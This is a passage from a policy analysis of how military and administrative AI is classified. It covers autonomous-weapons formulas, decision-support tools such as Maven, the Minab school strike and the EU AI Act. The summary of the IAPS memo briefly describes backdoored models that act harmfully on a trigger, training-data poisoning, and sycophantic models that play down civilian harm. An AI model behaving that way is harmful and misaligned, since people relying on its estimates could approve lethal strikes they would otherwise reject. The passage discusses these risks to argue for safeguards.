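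"Meaningful" is about as vague as "appropriate", but it has the advantage of setting some minimum. A person who approves targets without looking at them has no meaningful control, whereas an official could decide that very little human judgment is appropriate for a particular weapon. British policy uses both words, which suggests that they differ less than the campaign literature implies.

### Two tiers, and the Red Cross's reasons for a ban

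The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, wants rules more specific than any of these phrases. Its June 2026 paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, supports a "two-tier" approach:

- **Prohibit** autonomous weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of violating the law of war, including unpredictable ones and those that target people directly.
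- **Restrict** the rest by limiting their types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of their use. A limit on scale could be a maximum number of strikes.

The ICRC's main concern is that users of an autonomous weapon probably won't know who or what it will strike, or when and where. A commander who doesn't know that can hardly judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. The ICRC thinks AI makes this problem worse, particularly AI that can respond differently to the same input.

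It also objects on ethical grounds to letting machines make life-and-death decisions, most strongly when the target is a person. The law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, but in practice a sensor may not recognise either.

In a working paper for the August 2026 session, the ICRC (2026) proposed restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", meaning objects that are military in themselves, such as tanks. A school from which soldiers are firing can also become a lawful target, but only because of how it is being used, which is much harder for software to establish than the shape of a vehicle.

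Supporters of autonomous weapons expect more precision and fewer human errors. The ICRC replies that the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts have brought widespread devastation instead of better outcomes for civilians. That is a reason to distrust the supporters' claims, but it is weak evidence about autonomy because so much else in those wars affected civilians. The ICRC also cites the CCW protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before they were widely used. This precedent is encouraging but imperfect, since the same ICRC paper says autonomous weapons are already in use and spreading fast.

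The Geneva drafts adopted only part of the first tier. The expert group's *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) would have had states refrain from making, acquiring or transferring lethal autonomous weapons that are incapable of lawful use. This is hardly controversial, since the UN General Assembly had already reaffirmed in resolution 80/57 that nobody may use such weapons. A ban on targeting people would go further because it would rule out some attacks on soldiers that are lawful today. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC's law blog on 3 December 2026, calls for states to revisit the proposed ban.

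### What the expert group adopted

The main phrase in the Geneva drafts was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It would let the required control vary with the setting, so a drone over a town might need a live link while one over open sea might not. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an early draft from November 2024 would have banned the use of weapons that operate without such control.

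In September 2025, delegations were still debating what human control meant, according to *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025). The Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, later moved the term from the draft's section on existing law to its section on duties specific to these weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. This made human control look more like a new obligation, which governments satisfied with existing law had reason to resist.

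The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Presenting it the following week, in den Bosch described a requirement of "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report specifies how people are to exercise that control and judgment. It also includes prohibitions, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility. The risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

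Word order may matter. In "human judgement and control", "human" naturally describes both nouns. "Control and human judgment" arguably allows technical control, such as software that keeps a drone inside its area, as long as a person supplies the judgment. The stated purpose of control also matters. If the purpose is to ensure compliance with the law, a commander who can comply without a live link may not need one.

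Türkiye interpreted the text permissively in the closing session. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase. The delegate also said that one provision on human control allows autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. This is Türkiye's interpretation, not the group's, but it shows what a state could still do after accepting the text.

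The report's working definition covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to the Chair's record of the group's understanding, a system is attacking a specific group of targets if the attackers have picked out a particular formation themselves, but it remains within the definition if they give it a class of targets and it determines which objects to attack. The drone hunting for any tank is therefore a lethal autonomous weapon under the Geneva definition and an autonomous weapon under the US one.

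The two definitions can still classify the same weapon differently. The Pentagon classifies some homing missiles partly by the tactics their crews follow, while the Geneva definition depends only on a system's capability, whatever its designers intended. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari thinks the Geneva wording could apply very broadly. Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated", whereas the final one requires only that they operate together. In a network of sensors and software, the components that make up the weapon might change from one strike to the next. Sari suggests that states might then have to conduct legal reviews of equipment that is not a weapon, because it may contribute to an autonomous one. The Chair maintained that the new wording did not change the meaning.

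### The safeguards that disappeared

The text lost several provisions just before the group adopted it. The Washington Post reported on 26 September that American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours cutting it. The Post cited documents it had seen and three people familiar with the talks. According to NV's account of the Post story, *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), the diplomats removed requirements that systems function in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that users consider ethics. They also removed a requirement that people verify AI-identified targets before a strike. Each of the two countries had about ten lawyers there, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The cameras were off and civil-society observers had left the room, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report on the Post's story for China's state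 news agency.

Public records support parts of this account. In its August paper, the ICRC (2026) praised a paragraph of the July draft that required predictability and reliability. Austria later complained to the other parties that a few delegations had brought "fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. It didn't name the delegations. The Post's sources said they were American and Russian, and neither government responded to the newspaper's questions.

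The deleted verification clause would have affected the tank drone most. Depending on its exact wording, a person might have had to look at each tank before the drone fired, which is impossible without a link. The Post noted that the Pentagon's 2023 directive has provisions similar to several of those deleted. A government may well accept a safeguard in a directive it can rewrite but resist it in a text that could become a treaty.

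Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

### The November review conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. The talks ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, the conference told the expert group "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, according to the Guardian's report as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

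The legal news site Jurist reports that the group will work on it in 2027 and 2028. By the end of that period, the group is due to have drafted substantive provisions and recommended either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Sputnik's *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026) reports that the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the work would establish which weapons the law of war prohibits and which ones states may regulate. The plan therefore still has two tiers, prohibition and regulation, though they may not be legally binding.

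The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. At the preparatory meeting in September, its delegate had called human control important but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods. Existing law does apply, but governments that accept the same basic rules have defined the human role in several different ways, so the law evidently doesn't settle how much control it requires. Russia is content to leave that unsettled, and under the CCW's consensus rule a single objection can block a mandate.

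Bot Mutiny reports that seven countries (Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand, Austria, Belgium and Ireland) led the campaign for binding rules and wanted to negotiate them within a year. Stop Killer Robots uses the title *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the 98 as supporting such an instrument or open to negotiating one. The Swiss government called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. The mandate does not change how a weapon is classified now, because the elements are not law and the instrument does not yet exist.

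### The American and Chinese statements

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. By China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks includes that agreement. Without a text, we can't tell whether "involved" means approving each strike or only launching the drone. The Chinese phrase is in writing, but it concerns AI in general and doesn't define control.

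### The tank drone under each formula

In this hypothetical case, the area is ten kilometres square and contains a few farms, and jamming will probably cut the radio link soon after launch.

| Formula | Is the drone allowed? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| US: appropriate levels of human judgment | Yes, after senior approval | Whether the reviewers are satisfied |
| UK: appropriate human oversight | Probably | Whether limits set before launch count as oversight |
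| NATO: judgment, care and clear responsibility | Probably | Whether an identified person is answerable |
| Australia | No published answer | In practice, the ally's standard |
| Meaningful human control, all five German criteria compulsory | No | Nobody can intervene once the link fails |
| Meaningful human control, criteria weighed together | Possibly | How well the commander can predict the strikes |
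| Geneva elements of September 2026 | Probably, though they bind nobody | Whether the commander can understand the likely effects |
| ICRC's two tiers | Possibly, since tanks are military by nature | Whether it is predictable and the limits are tight enough |

The two-hour flight is the hardest part of this mission to defend. A vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers 80 kilometres in that time, so ambulances or fleeing families that were far from the area at launch could be beside a tank when the drone attacks it. In ten minutes, the vehicle would cover less than seven kilometres, and what the commander saw before launch would still be fairly reliable. The longer flight might be acceptable over empty desert.

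A limit on strikes reduces the harm from a different danger, misidentified targets. If the drone mistakes tractors for tanks, a one-strike limit means it destroys one tractor instead of several. Restoring the radio link would also help, but only if an operator has enough time and a good enough picture to notice the mistake.

If the commander changes the target from tanks to soldiers, the ICRC's first tier prohibits the mission, even over empty desert with a perfect communications link. None of the other formulas, as worded, includes this ban.

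## Classifying military AI that advises people rather than firing weapons

A decision-support system analyses, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. For example, software could search satellite images, list twelve vehicles that look like tanks, rank them and suggest an aircraft to attack each one. An officer would then approve the list, and pilots would fly the missions. Neither the Pentagon's autonomy directive nor the definition that the Geneva experts adopted in September 2026 covers this kind of software.

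Software that calculates how many trucks a battalion needs is also decision support. The directive's test of who selects the target can't distinguish between decision-support systems, because officially a person always selects the target.

### Eighteen tasks that come before target selection

*Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (Grand-Clément, 2023), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), divides military work into "upstream" and "downstream" tasks. The downstream tasks are selecting a target and engaging it. Upstream tasks come earlier, and Grand-Clément identified 18 of them from the literature, interviews and an expert workshop.

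| Area | Number of tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Command and control | 8 | Identifying the most relevant targets, choosing weapons, estimating collateral damage |
| Information management | 7 | Merging sensor data, analysing terrain, summarising findings |
| Logistics | 2 | Moving people and equipment, monitoring their condition |
| Training | 1 | Instruction and simulation |

"Upstream" describes when a task happens, not how dangerous it is. Target analysis, the first task on the list, includes using image recognition to identify people and buildings to attack or avoid. Estimating collateral damage (the harm a strike would do to civilians and their property) is also upstream, though a commander may rely on the estimate to decide whether the strike is lawful. The list leaves out personnel management, payroll and fraud detection, so it covers little of what a defence ministry would call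 enterprise work.

When an officer approves a ranked list without changes, "identifying the most relevant targets" is no different from selecting one. Grand-Clément offers the tasks as a framework for discussion, not as military doctrine, and they are most useful as a checklist of functions to classify.

She also lists capabilities that experts thought feasible by 2035. One would check whether a target fits the rules of engagement, and another would give a quick first legal opinion, though the experts did not expect it to replace military lawyers. If a headquarters uses such tools together, an officer might treat a proposed target, a low casualty estimate and a favourable legal opinion as three independent checks, even if all three rely on the same outdated record.

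### Why "military AI" is too broad to classify

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that a criticism of one military system often does not apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. They group systems by use, including intelligence processing, target recommendation, control of weapons, logistics and office work.

Even two intelligence tools can fail in different ways, so a good test result for one is almost no evidence that the other is reliable. MetaConstellation, made by the data company Palantir, combines feeds from satellites, radar, acoustic detectors, ships' tracking signals and social media, and alerts users when conditions they set are met. Clearview AI's tool matches faces against a collection that the company says contains 10 billion images. To judge a face match, an analyst needs to know how often the tool confuses similar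 people and how clear the photograph was. For a MetaConstellation alert, the analyst needs to know other things, such as whether one of the feeds is a week old.

Wood and colleagues mostly examine the systems themselves, although they say the circumstances of use usually matter more to whether a use is permissible. Risk classification must account for these circumstances because the same face-matching software may be used to identify a dead soldier or to decide whom to detain at a checkpoint.

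### The argument that a human decision is not enough

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision support has escaped scrutiny because policymakers hold a "flawed presumption" that people still exercise judgment when software only shapes their decisions. They argue that the software has already narrowed the decision before the person sees it, and that people under time pressure can't easily verify its recommendations.

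In their worked example, analysts ask a system to find and rank targets. The system combines intercepted messages, satellite images and civilians' social media posts, then lists targets with a confidence level, sources and a collateral damage estimate for each. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. Then new intelligence suggests the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft and weapons already nearby. The only available munition has a larger blast radius. The system updates its estimate, and the commander, the targeting officer and a military lawyer weigh the risk of losing the target against the extra danger to civilians.

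The people who decide whether to approve a strike make a real judgment about a difficult trade-off, but they rely on the system's numbers. If its estimate is based on four civilians being nearby when there are forty, they can deliberate conscientiously and still approve a strike they would have rejected had they known the correct number.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe several ways in which the numbers could go wrong. An enemy could feed the system false sensor data or corrupt the data its developers train it on. Someone could tamper with the model so that it behaves normally in tests but harmfully when it meets a particular trigger. The model could also be sycophantic, playing down expected civilian harm because its users want to go ahead. Researchers have seen such failures in experiments with advanced models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider them plausible in military systems,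 but that is not evidence that they have happened there. They also worry that staff may trust the output too readily (automation bias) or lose the skill to do the analysis themselves.

The memo recommends research on reliability, standards for buying these systems, training for the people who use them, and an update to the autonomy directive. The update would:

- make a specific person accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations of lethal force
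- require operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of targeting
- preserve logs and readable records of the model's reasoning
- require lawyers to review the system as a "means or method of warfare"

This is more practical than sending every recommendation program to the three senior officials who review autonomous weapons, because the units that use the software would do most of the work. The weakest part is the word "carefully", which sets no minimum time and doesn't list the evidence an operator must open, so a unit could comply by clicking through the targets more slowly. Readable reasoning helps only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. The memo asks for faithful records, but testing whether a record is faithful is much harder than checking that it exists.

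### The argument that these tools can preserve judgment

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) are more optimistic in *Beyond Targeting*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They start with the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried in 2020. By 2022, 20 people in the corps were using it to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 Iraq war. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco look for other military processes that might improve as much, and describe two tools that do not yet exist.

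One proposed tool would keep artillery units supplied with ammunition, since units that find targets faster also run out of shells sooner. Planners now forecast demand, collect stock reports from the units, write an order and arrange delivery, mostly by voice, email and spreadsheet. The stock reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. The tool would continuously update a draft order, which a commander would review before sending. It would also plan delivery routes much as parcel companies do, but with data on threats along the road.

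The other tool would help with the air tasking cycle, the process that produces each day's orders for military flights. Planners prioritise hundreds of targets, choose a weapon for each, match weapons to aircraft and crews, add refuelling and escorts, and write up the orders with callsigns and radio frequencies. This takes 72 hours, a timeline that dates from the Vietnam War. Commanders keep a few aircraft on alert for urgent targets, but they can't easily strike dozens of planned targets a day or two early. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would leave mission planning to people and have the tool collect data, schedule aircraft and generate documents.

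They rightly point out that the existing process is not a safe baseline. Staff at different headquarters keep target lists in separate spreadsheets, and mismatched versions can lead to strikes on civilians or friendly troops. A shared, current list would reduce that danger. In both cases, they think the main obstacle is getting access to the data, not writing the software.

The claim about preserving judgment is weaker for targeting. With a team of 20 instead of 2,000, far fewer people might recognise a building or remember that it changed hands. Many of the 2,000 were probably moving information around rather than checking it, so the loss is smaller than the ratio suggests, but there is still some loss. A shorter cycle also leaves less time to notice a mistake, unless the headquarters uses some of the saved hours for verification.

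The two papers mostly discuss different functions, so they conflict less than their titles suggest. CSET's case is strongest for supply and scheduling, where a planner can check a draft against stock levels or available aircraft. The IAPS memo is about target lists.

### What separates low risk from high

One useful test is how close the output is to the use of force. A summary of road conditions may pass through several people before it affects a strike, while a target recommendation may need only one approval. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that once a person approves, Maven can automatically pass target information and fire orders to artillery units, so the approval may be the last human act before the orders reach the guns.

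Anyone classifying a system also has to find out whether a person can verify its output. Verification requires evidence that the system did not produce, the skill to interpret that evidence, and enough time. An officer with ten minutes can often verify the output using a recent photograph and a map of protected sites, but can't if the only information available is a confidence score of 94%.

The remaining test is whether the system removes options before anyone sees them. An officer can reject a bad option on a list but can't choose one that the software has already discarded. In the IAPS example, the analyst restricts the search to weapons already nearby, so a smaller bomb an hour away is left out. The analyst knows about this restriction, but if the software had applied it unasked, the commander might have thought the larger bomb was the only choice.

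Applied to some of the functions above, the tests give roughly these results:

| Function | Closeness to force | Can a person verify it? | What may go unseen | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting callsigns and frequencies for flight orders | Indirect | Yes, against set formats | Little | Low |
| Drafting an ammunition order | Indirect | Usually, against stock records | Other depots and routes | Moderate |
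| Matching aircraft and bombs to approved targets | Close | Partly | Smaller weapons, later strikes | High |
| Ranking targets | Very close | Only with the underlying evidence | Discarded or outdated information | High |
| Estimating civilian casualties | Very close | Often not in a hurry | Assumptions about who is present | High |

The ratings depend on the setting. An ammunition order for a training exercise is low risk, while one for a battery under attack could determine whether its crew survives. When a strike is planned for next month, people have time to check the target ranking in ways that nobody could during a battle.

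### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours. Within a month the figure was 13,000. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the region, wrote in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

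A single team handling a thousand targets in a day, one at a time, would have about 86 seconds for each. In practice, many people work in parallel. Twenty teams sharing the load equally would have almost 29 minutes per target, and staff could have examined many of the targets long before the war. The strike count alone is therefore not enough to work out how long people spent reviewing each target. Assessing a claim of careful human review also requires knowing how many reviewers there were and when they did the work.

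Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely performed as programmed, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said the military was using these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thought leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. If he is right, the campaign could be a mistake even if every target passed a careful check, because no one used the software to assess whether more strikes would help.

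### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials cited in AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report, said it killed more than 150 people, including around 120 schoolchildren. Iranian state media put the total at 168. There is little doubt that the missiles were American. An initial US military inquiry found American forces likely responsible, and a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe the same. But the US government has not directly accepted responsibility, as the Associated Press noted in The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

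The UN experts concluded that the strike was aimed at the school building, not the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. They found no evidence that the school was used for military purposes and said it was clearly identifiable as a civilian site. By their account, American forces had intelligence that a senior commander was there but did not adequately verify it. They considered the strike reckless and a war crime. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an openly partisan account, reports that the State Department said it did not find the experts' report credible. Washington did not answer the experts' requests for information.

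AI's role is disputed. Bloomberg's sources in the internal review said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They also said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the American campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises that reporting and the retired general David Petraeus's belief that a person made the final decision.

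Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military leaders who said that the Minab compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from intelligence and satellite images, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data-processing programs had caused the error. It also reported that Anthropic's Claude, which worked with Maven, helped to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

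These accounts are partly compatible. Software can recommend a site based on a record that some people failed to update, and a different person can then make the final decision about it. In that case, "a human decided" is true but explains very little. A log showing how the school got on the list, who reviewed it and what evidence they opened would settle the matter.

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform alerted staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If so, the platform did part of what a good decision-support system should do, but the control failed because staff could dismiss the alert and continue. A stronger control would have been an approval point, where the platform holds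 any target whose intelligence is older than a set limit until an analyst attaches a recent image and signs for it.

The Minab target also weakens the idea that the 86-second tempo was the whole problem. A school is a fixed site, so if planners chose it in advance, somebody could have checked it weeks earlier without slowing the campaign.

As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its own findings. Egypt Independent reports that investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, and that an official said the later delay was because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps that needed further examination. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections. According to Crust News' summary of that story, the report blames flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance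 on AI. Without the report, Minab is good evidence that formal human approval can fail badly, but not of how much Maven contributed to the failure.

### Checking AI with AI, or without it

After the strike, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The expansion makes some sense because people are slow at comparing thousands of old labels with new satellite images, and a false alarm wastes only an analyst's time. But verifying intelligence is a separate function from ranking targets and needs its own classification, even if both run on one platform. The dangerous error in verification is failing to flag a school, particularly if analysts stop looking at the sites the AI has passed.

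An American bill of July 2026 takes the opposite approach and would require the military to confirm AI-proposed targets using sources obtained without AI. This would keep reviewers from being falsely reassured by several AI outputs that agree because they share a source, and would give them evidence besides the system's own explanation.

Minab shows why it is not sufficient to require confirmation from a source obtained without AI. By most accounts, the underlying error was an old entry in a military database that people maintained. An officer who looked up the school there would have found a source that met this requirement and confirmed the target. A confirmation rule therefore needs to cover the age of the evidence as well as its origin. It also needs a workable definition of "without AI". Militaries increasingly use AI to filter and merge the data that analysts receive, so software may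 have selected the photograph that a person interprets. A strict definition could rule out most modern intelligence, while a loose one could let a system indirectly confirm its own suggestion.

### The 2024 national-security framework

The nearest American equivalent to a risk classification for these functions is the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which the Biden White House issued in October 2024. It sorted uses of AI in national-security systems into three categories.

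Prohibited uses included tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, and removing the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Agencies also could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, one of UNIDIR's upstream tasks, unless they had rigorously tested the system and had it overseen by trained staff responsible for such estimates. This last rule was a condition rather than a ban, but it reflected the view that AI that only advises people can be as dangerous as a weapon.

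**High-impact uses** were, roughly, those whose output was a principal basis for decisions that could seriously endanger national security, rights or safety. Labelling a person as a suspected terrorist was one example. Agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, monitor it and train operators not to rely on it too much. (The civilian government uses the same term for a category of its own, under separate rules.)

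**Uses affecting federal personnel** included decisions on hiring, promotion and dismissal. These uses carried extra duties to employees, such as human review of adverse decisions. An intelligence agency's promotion software could therefore face stricter rules than its mapping software, even though only the maps might be used on a battlefield.

The framework was better than dividing AI into weapons and everything else, because it accounted for what a decision could do to people. Its main gap was target ranking, which was not on the prohibited list. An agency had to judge for itself whether a ranked list was a "principal basis" for a strike or one input among several, and an agency in a hurry has an incentive to call it one input.

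These categories may no longer bind agencies. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, which ordered the update of the autonomy directive, set a national-security AI policy that favours faster adoption. An official who classifies a function under the 2024 framework should be able to cite a current instruction that keeps the framework in force. If there is none, the condition on casualty estimates is still worth adopting as a local rule, because it requires little more than a tested tool and a trained person who is accountable for the estimate.

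## Classifying business and administrative AI under civilian rules

Most business and administrative AI falls under civilian rules. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is a law that binds companies and public bodies in all member states. In the United States, a memorandum from the White House budget office governs how federal agencies use AI. Four ordinary functions show how both work:

- A CV-screening tool ranks 500 applications for a job, and a recruiter reads the top 30.
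- An invoice checker compares suppliers' bills with purchase orders and holds back any that don't match.
- A benefits-fraud flag scores people who receive a state benefit and picks cases for an investigator.
- A meeting summariser turns a recording into a page of notes.

### Uses outside the EU Act

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* starts with whether the software is an AI system. Many invoice checkers only apply rules that a programmer wrote, such as "hold the bill if it exceeds the order by 2%". These are usually not AI under the Act, so the classification ends there.

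Article 2 excludes personal use outside work and systems developed solely for scientific research. It also excludes AI sold or used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor.

The word "exclusively" in the Act's military exclusion affects how the rules apply to a defence ministry's office software. If a vendor sells the same CV-screening tool to banks and to the ministry, the vendor has to meet the Act's requirements because the product also has a civilian purpose. The ministry's duties as a user are less clear. It could argue that all its recruitment serves defence, but an applicant for a job in its accounts department could reply that hiring an accountant is ordinary personnel work. The Act's text does not settle this, so a ministry that relies on the exclusion for an administrative function should write down why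 the purpose is military.

### Prohibited uses

*AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, describes four levels of risk and lists nine prohibited practices at the highest level. Two of these are relevant to office work. The first is emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A video-interview tool that rates candidates' enthusiasm from their faces would probably break this rule. The second is social scoring, which roughly means treating people badly because of unrelated or trivial behaviour. A system that flags benefits fraud could come close to this if it used data on who a claimant's friends are.

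The ninth ban covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to EUbusiness's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps comes into force* (2026).

No amount of human oversight makes a prohibited use lawful. A recruiter who double-checks every emotion score is still using a banned tool.

### The Annex III list

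A permitted use of AI can be high-risk in two ways. The first is when the AI is a product, such as a medical device or lift, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. The second, which matters more for administrative work, is when the use is listed in Annex III of the Act.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out the list's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list covers only the specific uses named under each area. Employment, for example, includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, but not booking interview rooms.

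Under the draft guidelines, a system's risk class depends on whether its intended purpose includes a listed use, and having a person approve the output does not change that purpose. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) notes that hiring tools may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. This approach is sensible because, if a promise of human approval could lower the class, vendors would escape the duty to make that approval effective.

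The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, defines the intended purpose. Anyone classifying a system should therefore read the vendor's instructions and marketing as well as observe the software in use. But under Article 25, a company that uses a system for a listed purpose its provider did not intend can legally become the provider, with all the provider's duties. An employer may become a provider this way without anyone noticing if an HR manager uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs.

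A vendor cannot avoid a stricter risk classification by splitting a tool into harmless parts. If one module extracts candidates' qualifications, a second compares them with the job and a third sorts the results, the European Commission would classify the combination as one system. It applies the same principle to linked AI agents.

### The exceptions, and why profiling defeats them

Article 6(3) removes a system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four conditions, of which a system has to meet at least one. The examples here are illustrations:

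- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a single format.
- It improves work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a rejection letter.
- It detects departures from earlier decisions, such as one teacher's unusually low marks, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment, such as by translating an applicant's documents.

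According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation does not count as preparatory under the draft guidelines. So a vendor can't describe a ranking of candidates as preparation for the recruiter's choice.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for an exception. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, finances, reliability or behaviour. The exceptions are meant for software that handles related tasks while people do the evaluating. Once software has scored a candidate 43 out of 100, it has already done the evaluation, and the next person to read the file starts from that score.

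The rule may cover some fairly harmless tools, but it is hard to dispute because the software's output usually shows whether it scores people. A vendor and a regulator can disagree for months over "materially influencing", which is a matter of degree.

Providers judge for themselves whether an exception applies, and they have an incentive to decide that it does. To limit this, the Act requires them to write an assessment before the system goes on sale. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the assessment must explain why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition for an exception it meets and why, and why it performs no profiling. The provider must also register the system in an EU database.

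The 2026 amendments, known as the digital omnibus, kept both duties but removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the database entry. A national authority can still demand the full assessment, but a journalist or a rejected applicant will see only which condition the provider relied on. A company buying an "exempt" tool should ask for the assessment as part of the contract.

### What the overseer must be able to do

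Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
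- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Article 14 requires these abilities but does not generally require a person to approve each output, so a human on the loop can satisfy it. For a CV-screening tool, this person might be a recruiter who can see why the software ranked an applicant 212th and can move the applicant up. A recruiter who sees only the top 30 of 500 applicants cannot override the other 470 results.

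Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, has a stricter rule. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. This puts two humans in the loop, and the separation matters because a second person who sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match adds little. A large exception covers policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate, though a false match in those fields can lead to an arrest.

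Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Authority is the easiest of these to neglect. For example, a junior recruiter who can override the system's ranking has little freedom to do so if they must justify every departure from it to a manager but never have to justify following it.

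Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. A regulator could reasonably read "necessary support" as including enough time. Until one does, an employer could appoint a well-trained person to review 400 rejections a day and claim to comply.

### When the EU duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The omnibus came into force less than a week before that date and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates.

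| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
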